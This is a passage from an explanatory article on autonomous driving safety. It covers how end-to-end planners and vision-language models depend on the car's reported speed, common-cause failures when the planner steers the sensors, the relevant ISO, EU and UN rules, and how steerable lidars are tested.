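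The separation leaves the scene-driven branch without the car's speed, so it cannot fully correct for the car's own movement between images, and moving objects blur. The scene-driven branch is therefore trained to produce a map like the ego-driven one. With two branches but without this extra training, planned paths differed from a human driver's by an average of 0.62 metres, and 0.15% of them led to a collision. The extra training reduced these figures to 0.58 metres and 0.08%. Later additions brought the paths closer to the human driver's, with an average error of 0.47 metres, but raised the collision rate to 0.12%.

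One component also uses the planned path to select what to process. The network drafts a path, picks points along it and examines the map features near each point. This lowered the collision rate to 0.12%, from 0.15% with a standard method that does not follow the draft path. A cyclist coming from the side might be far from the chosen points, but the network also uses detected objects from the rest of the scene. Tang and colleagues give no separate results for objects away from the planned path.

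### What happened when the speed was wrong

Tang and colleagues tested how much the networks relied on ego status by giving them false speeds while leaving the camera images unchanged. Their version of VAD received ego status while building its overhead map, so its scores differ from those in the earlier study. The table shows the planned paths' average distance from the human driver's path and the share that led to a collision.

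| Speed supplied | VAD: error | AdaptiveAD: error | VAD: collisions | AdaptiveAD: collisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True speed | 0.61 m | 0.47 m | 0.28% | 0.12% |
| Zero | 5.54 m | 4.08 m | 2.18% | 1.13% |
| Half | 3.05 m | 2.41 m | 0.63% | 0.25% |
| One and a half times | 3.22 m | 2.74 m | 1.05% | 0.76% |
| 100 m/s | 14.93 m | 5.06 m | 6.26% | 4.86% |

AdaptiveAD did better in every row, but it still depended heavily on the supplied speed. With the speed set to zero, its error grew about ninefold, almost the same factor as VAD's. At half speed, both errors grew about fivefold. AdaptiveAD's error grew by a clearly smaller factor than VAD's only at 100 metres a second, or 360 km/h, which a simple check could reject as impossible in city traffic.

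AdaptiveAD also did better in turns, where carrying straight on is wrong. VAD's error rose from 0.62 metres on straight roads to 0.91 in turns, while AdaptiveAD's rose from 0.47 to 0.63. In Bench2Drive, a simulator where the network's commands move the car, AdaptiveAD passed 19% of its tests when given the true speed and 6% when given a speed of zero. VAD passed 17% and 3%.

These tests measure the effect of a false speed, not the ability to notice an obstacle. The only evidence on obstacles is one illustrated scene, in which VAD planned a path into a stopped vehicle and AdaptiveAD steered around it.

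In VAD, expectation gained its influence when the network combined the car's motion with the camera images, before it planned a path. Even blank images had little effect on the plan in the 2023 study, so more measurements would probably not have changed much.

*Speed in the Blind Spot* (Winter, Englmeier and Flohr, 2026) tested the effect of extra images on vision-language models, which take images and text and answer in words. The models had to judge whether the car was stopped, slow or moving at moderate speed. On a score that gives each class equal weight, random guessing would get 33%. The best score was 45% from images alone and 82% when the question included the true speed. When the researchers gave six of the models a false speed, the median score fell to 11%. Giving the models five images from the previous two seconds instead of one did not protect them against the false speed.

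Relying on a stated speed is reasonable, since a car's speed sensor is normally accurate. But the models did not reliably check it against the images, even though their internal signals contained useful information about speed. Winter and colleagues used a simple statistical method to estimate speed from those signals in three models that received five images and no stated speed. The average errors were 4.7 to 5.8 km/h, while the models' own answers were off by 10.2 to 16.8 km/h. Additional training on the task raised one model's score from 41% to 90% with the same five images.

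## Safety standards and the case for an independent check

In the San Francisco and Tempe crashes, the sensors kept measuring the bus and the woman, so better software could have corrected the forecasts. If the planner also directs the sensors, perception is no longer a separate check on the plan, because one error can lead the planner both to choose a dangerous path and to turn the sensors away from the hazard on it.

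### When two safeguards fail together

A common-cause failure occurs when a single cause defeats two or more safeguards that engineers had counted as separate. Suppose the planner makes a dangerous error in one encounter out of 1,000, and perception fails to detect the hazard in time just as often. If the two failures are independent, both happen in one encounter out of a million.

Now suppose that a share c of the planner's errors also turn the sensors away, so that perception is certain to miss the hazard. If p is the chance of a planning error and q is the chance that perception misses the hazard for some other reason, the chance that both fail is:

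P = p × (c + (1 − c) q)

| Planning errors that also turn the sensors away | Chance that both safeguards fail |
|---|---|
| None | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1% | 1 in 91,000 |
| 10% | 1 in 9,900 |
| All | 1 in 1,000 |

Better sensors hardly help once the failures are linked. If perception became ten times as reliable, the failure rate would fall to 1 in 10 million with independent failures, but only from 1 in 9,900 to 1 in 10,000 with a 10% link.

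In track-driven sensing, the internal map is the common cause, because an object missing from it affects both the plan and where the sensors are aimed.

### Faults and limitations

ISO 26262, the main international standard on electronic faults in road vehicles, requires engineers to analyse dependent failures, whose combined probability is not simply the product of their separate probabilities. These include common-cause failures and cascading failures, in which the failure of one part makes another fail. A faulty planner that turns a radar the wrong way could cause a cascading failure. Engineers should find this failure in their analysis if they count the sensor command as a connection between the planner and the radar.

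But a steered sensor can miss a hazard when nothing is faulty. In the left turn with two radars, both pointed where the ranking sent them, and neither measured the car running the red light. ISO 21448, the standard for "safety of the intended functionality" (SOTIF), covers hazards like this, which come from limited performance without a fault. Developers have to look for the conditions that expose such limits, and one would be a hazard in a direction that the current command neglects.

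A team might divide its work between the two standards, with one group testing whether the radar's motor jams and another testing whether the radar works in rain. Both groups could then fail to check whether the same decision produced both the vehicle's path and the radar's blind spot.

UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products, requires a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the vehicle is acceptably safe. A developer who argues that perception will catch planning errors would need evidence that perception and planning fail independently. These requirements are not specific to planner-controlled sensing, so they help only if someone recognises the problem.

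### What regulators require

European Union law comes closer to a direct requirement. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* requires a fully automated vehicle travelling at up to 60 km/h on urban and rural roads to avoid hitting a pedestrian who crosses in plain view at up to 5 km/h, or a cyclist at up to 15 km/h. This applies "independently from the specific manoeuvre" the vehicle is carrying out, so a manufacturer can't excuse hitting a cyclist on the right by saying the car was turning left.

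This affects where the sensors measure. By the formula used for the deer on the highway, a cyclist at 15 km/h on a collision course with a car at 60 km/h stays 14 degrees from straight ahead. For a car at 20 km/h, the angle is 37 degrees. If the dense scan extends only 10 degrees to each side, the background scan or another sensor has to find the cyclist. With the braking figures the regulation uses for road users cutting in, a car at 60 km/h needs 27 metres to stop, so it has to detect the cyclist before it gets that close.

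The rule for road users who cut into the car's lane applies only if they were "visible" for at least 0.72 seconds beforehand, which is about seven scans at ten scans a second. In the starting case of the Michigan calculation, the lidar had a 7.5% chance of detecting a new object in each scan, or a 42% chance of detecting it within seven scans. The regulation doesn't define "visible", which leaves room to argue that a miss is excusable because the car's own software had pointed the lidar elsewhere, though that excuse would make little sense.

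The regulation's documentation rules suit fixed sensors. A manufacturer must report where each sensor sits, what surrounds it and how precisely it must be installed. The manufacturer must also explain the system's control strategies, which would include sensor steering, but no item specifically requires a list of the directions that the sensors measure sparsely under each command. The regulation mentions separate backup systems only as examples of possible safety measures. Approval authorities must test how the vehicle responds to a fault in an individual unit. They could find the link between planning and sensing by making the planner send a wrong sensor command, but probably not by disabling one sensor at a time.

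The compulsory event record includes the time, position and software version for each collision, emergency manoeuvre and lane change, but not where the sensors were pointing. After a crash, that record alone would not show whether the lidar had measured the place where the victim stood.

A March 2026 amendment added rules for automated valet parking and opened the way to its mass production, according to Connected Automated Driving's *New EU rules pave the way for large-scale deployment* (2026).

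In June 2026 a United Nations forum approved the first global rules for fully autonomous driving systems, as UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports. The rules consist of a global technical regulation and draft UN Regulation 185. Each participating country is expected to work the global technical regulation into its own law unless it gives notice that it cannot. Regulation 185 is for countries that recognise one another's vehicle approvals. The United Nations (2026) notified governments of the draft on 30 July, and it will count as adopted after six months, at the end of January 2027, unless more than a fifth of them object.

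Both instruments rely on a safety case instead of fixed test procedures. Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) explains that manufacturers must show their system to be at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. This standard is awkward to apply to steered sensing, because a careful driver turning left also looks away from the right. The law firm Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) notes that authorities could demand demonstrations, audits or extra tests under the draft global regulation.

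Official summaries of the UN rules do not mention steered sensing. NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) lists six areas, including the driving task, testing, the safety case and monitoring after the vehicle enters service. An authority could ask about sensor commands under several of these, but it would have to do so on its own initiative. A proposed amendment listed in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) covers how manufacturers describe their response to failures, and mentions redundancy and diversity of systems. It would not obviously cover a vehicle that fails to measure the right place while every part is working. UN experts may address the problem more directly at a meeting in The Hague from 7 to 11 December 2026, since GlobalAutoRegs lists SOTIF and end-to-end systems on the agenda.

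National rules are still developing. The United States is updating its voluntary guidance, which may include chapters on the safety case and system capabilities. The comment period ends in July 2027, according to GlobalAutoRegs. China is preparing mandatory standards with more detailed technical requirements than the global regulation, according to Xinhua's *China co-develops first global technical regulation for automated driving systems* (2026).

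### Testing a lidar that changes its scan

A safety case needs measurements of what the sensors can do, and a steered lidar is hard to summarise in one set of figures. ISO's *Road vehicles — Test method for automotive lidar* (2026), the draft of ISO 13228, sets out how to measure a lidar's performance. It does not cover functional safety. Four of its tests show the difficulty:

- For range, testers place a dark target at different distances and count how many of the expected points the lidar records.
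- For angular resolution, they turn the lidar in tiny steps in front of a target that is half dark and half bright. The angle between two neighbouring points is the difference between the positions at which each crosses the boundary.
- For field of view, they turn the lidar each way until its outermost points detect the target less than 20% of the time.
- For frame frequency, they time the interval between complete scans of the whole view.

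A hypothetical lidar has a view 120 degrees wide and 20 degrees high. When it scans evenly, it fires 60,000 shots per scan and completes ten scans a second. Its region of interest is 20 degrees wide and 10 degrees high, and its range grows with the square root of the pulse energy.

| Command | Range | Angle between shots | Scans per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even scan | 200 m | 0.2° | 10 |
| Half the shots in the region | 200 m | 0.08° inside, 0.27° outside | 10 |
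| Region scanned more often | 200 m | 0.2° | 50 inside, 6.4 outside |
| Half as many shots, each with twice the energy | 283 m | 0.28° | 10 |

A maker could truthfully advertise a range of 283 metres, a resolution of 0.08 degrees and 50 scans a second, although no single command delivers all three. A command could also shrink the field of view by switching off its edges.

The draft allows for some of this variation by having testers repeat the point-density test in each direction if the lidar's resolution differs between directions. But ISO states that the tests for angular resolution and point density do not suit lidars with random scan patterns, so they can't be used on the random background scans in the Michigan and Tokyo designs.

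For a lidar that changes its pattern after detecting a target, the density measurement has to include the first scan, before the lidar has any information about where the target is. This comes close to testing a first sighting. Suppose the lidar puts 5 points per square degree on the target in the first scan and 50 in each of the next 19. The average of 48 hides the weak first scan, but the draft also requires the minimum, which is 5. However, it allows testers to combine several scans if the pattern varies. If they combined the scans in pairs, the first result would be 55 points and the rest 100, so the weak first scan would be much less noticeable.

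The density test also uses a target that is easy to detect, which would trigger the denser scan sooner than a pedestrian in a dark coat would. A laboratory bench test involves no planned manoeuvre, and the draft's lists of test conditions include the light, temperature and target, but not the command the lidar is following.

A test for planner-driven sensing would need to:

1. run every type of command the planner can send, and record which one was active
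2. hide the target behind a screen and reveal it at an unpredictable time and place, so that the system has no track
3. include small, dark targets
4. send some deliberately wrong commands that point away from the target
5. repeat the trials with the other sensors switched off, in case a camera detection was what redirected the lidar.

For each command, the most useful result would be the time taken to first detect an object in the worst direction. For a track-driven lidar, the testers would vary the number and position of existing tracks instead of the manoeuvre.

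The number of trials is manageable. To show with 95% confidence that a lidar misses a deadline less than 1% of the time, testers need 299 trials without a miss, because 0.99²⁹⁹ is just under 5%. Baidu's seven intents and eight regions make 56 combinations, so testing them all would take about 16,700 trials for one type of target. An automated rig running one trial every ten seconds could finish in two days.

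### Whether the backup has its own sensors

Some vehicles have a second system that brakes if the main one is about to cause a collision. In its 2018 safety report, General Motors said that the Cruise AV would operate safely even after a common-cause malfunction. The car had two main computers that ran at the same time and could diagnose each other's faults. It also had a "crash-imminent braking system" that could stop the car as a backup to the self-driving system.

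The second computer would protect against a breakdown of the first. But if both used the same ranking of regions, both would turn the radars the same way, even when the ranking was wrong. The backup braking could have guarded against such an error if it used fixed radars or lidars, which would have kept measuring the neglected side. If it relied on the turning radars, it would have had the same blind spot. General Motors does not say in its description which sensors the backup used.

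Volvo's factory emergency braking, which Uber had switched off before the Tempe crash, had its own sensors. The NTSB's crash report gives two reasons. Volvo's radar and Uber's used the same frequencies and could interfere with each other, and the brakes had no rule for handling commands from both systems. Uber dealt with both problems after the crash, but they show that adding a separate check takes some engineering.

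Mobileye, an Israeli maker of driver-assistance technology, has developed two complete perception systems for one car. One uses only cameras, the other only radar and lidar, and each builds its own internal map. This gives more protection than a second program reading the same data, but the two systems would no longer be independent if one planner steered the sensors in both.

A second program reading the same data can be a sufficient check on selective processing, but not on steered sensing. If a separate sensor is too expensive, the steered sensor's own controller could reject any command that leaves a direction unmeasured for too long. The planner must not be able to override this limit. The protected measurements could be random, with a calculable chance of detection, as with the light curtains, or they could come from a reserved budget like the one tested in Tokyo.

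A separate check must also avoid false alarms, because braking without reason can cause a rear-end collision. Uber's braking delay was meant to guard against such false alarms.

### Fixed sensors leave gaps too

A fixed scan does not guarantee detection either. Suppose a lidar's rows are 0.2 degrees apart and a box 20 centimetres high is lying on a highway. The lidar is certain to hit the box only within 57 metres, but a car travelling at 30 metres a second needs 90 metres to stop. At 90 metres, there is a 64% chance that a row crosses the box. A lidar that could narrow the gaps to 0.05 degrees would be certain to hit the box within 229 metres. The planner could command this finer scan of the lane ahead before the system had started tracking the box.

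The formula for linked failures shows when that extra detail is worth the risk. Suppose the fixed lidar misses one hazard in 100 and the steered one misses one in 1,000 when the planner directs it properly. Steering is safer only if the planner turns the lidar away from the hazard in fewer than about 0.9% of planning errors. No published estimate of that share seems to exist for any vehicle.

A car can use fixed sensors to cover everything within its stopping distance and aim steerable ones beyond it. At 50 km/h, with a half-second delay before braking, the fixed sensors need to cover only 23 metres, which inexpensive ones can do. At highway speed they need to detect the box at 90 metres, so the independent check would need a lidar nearly as good as the one it was checking.
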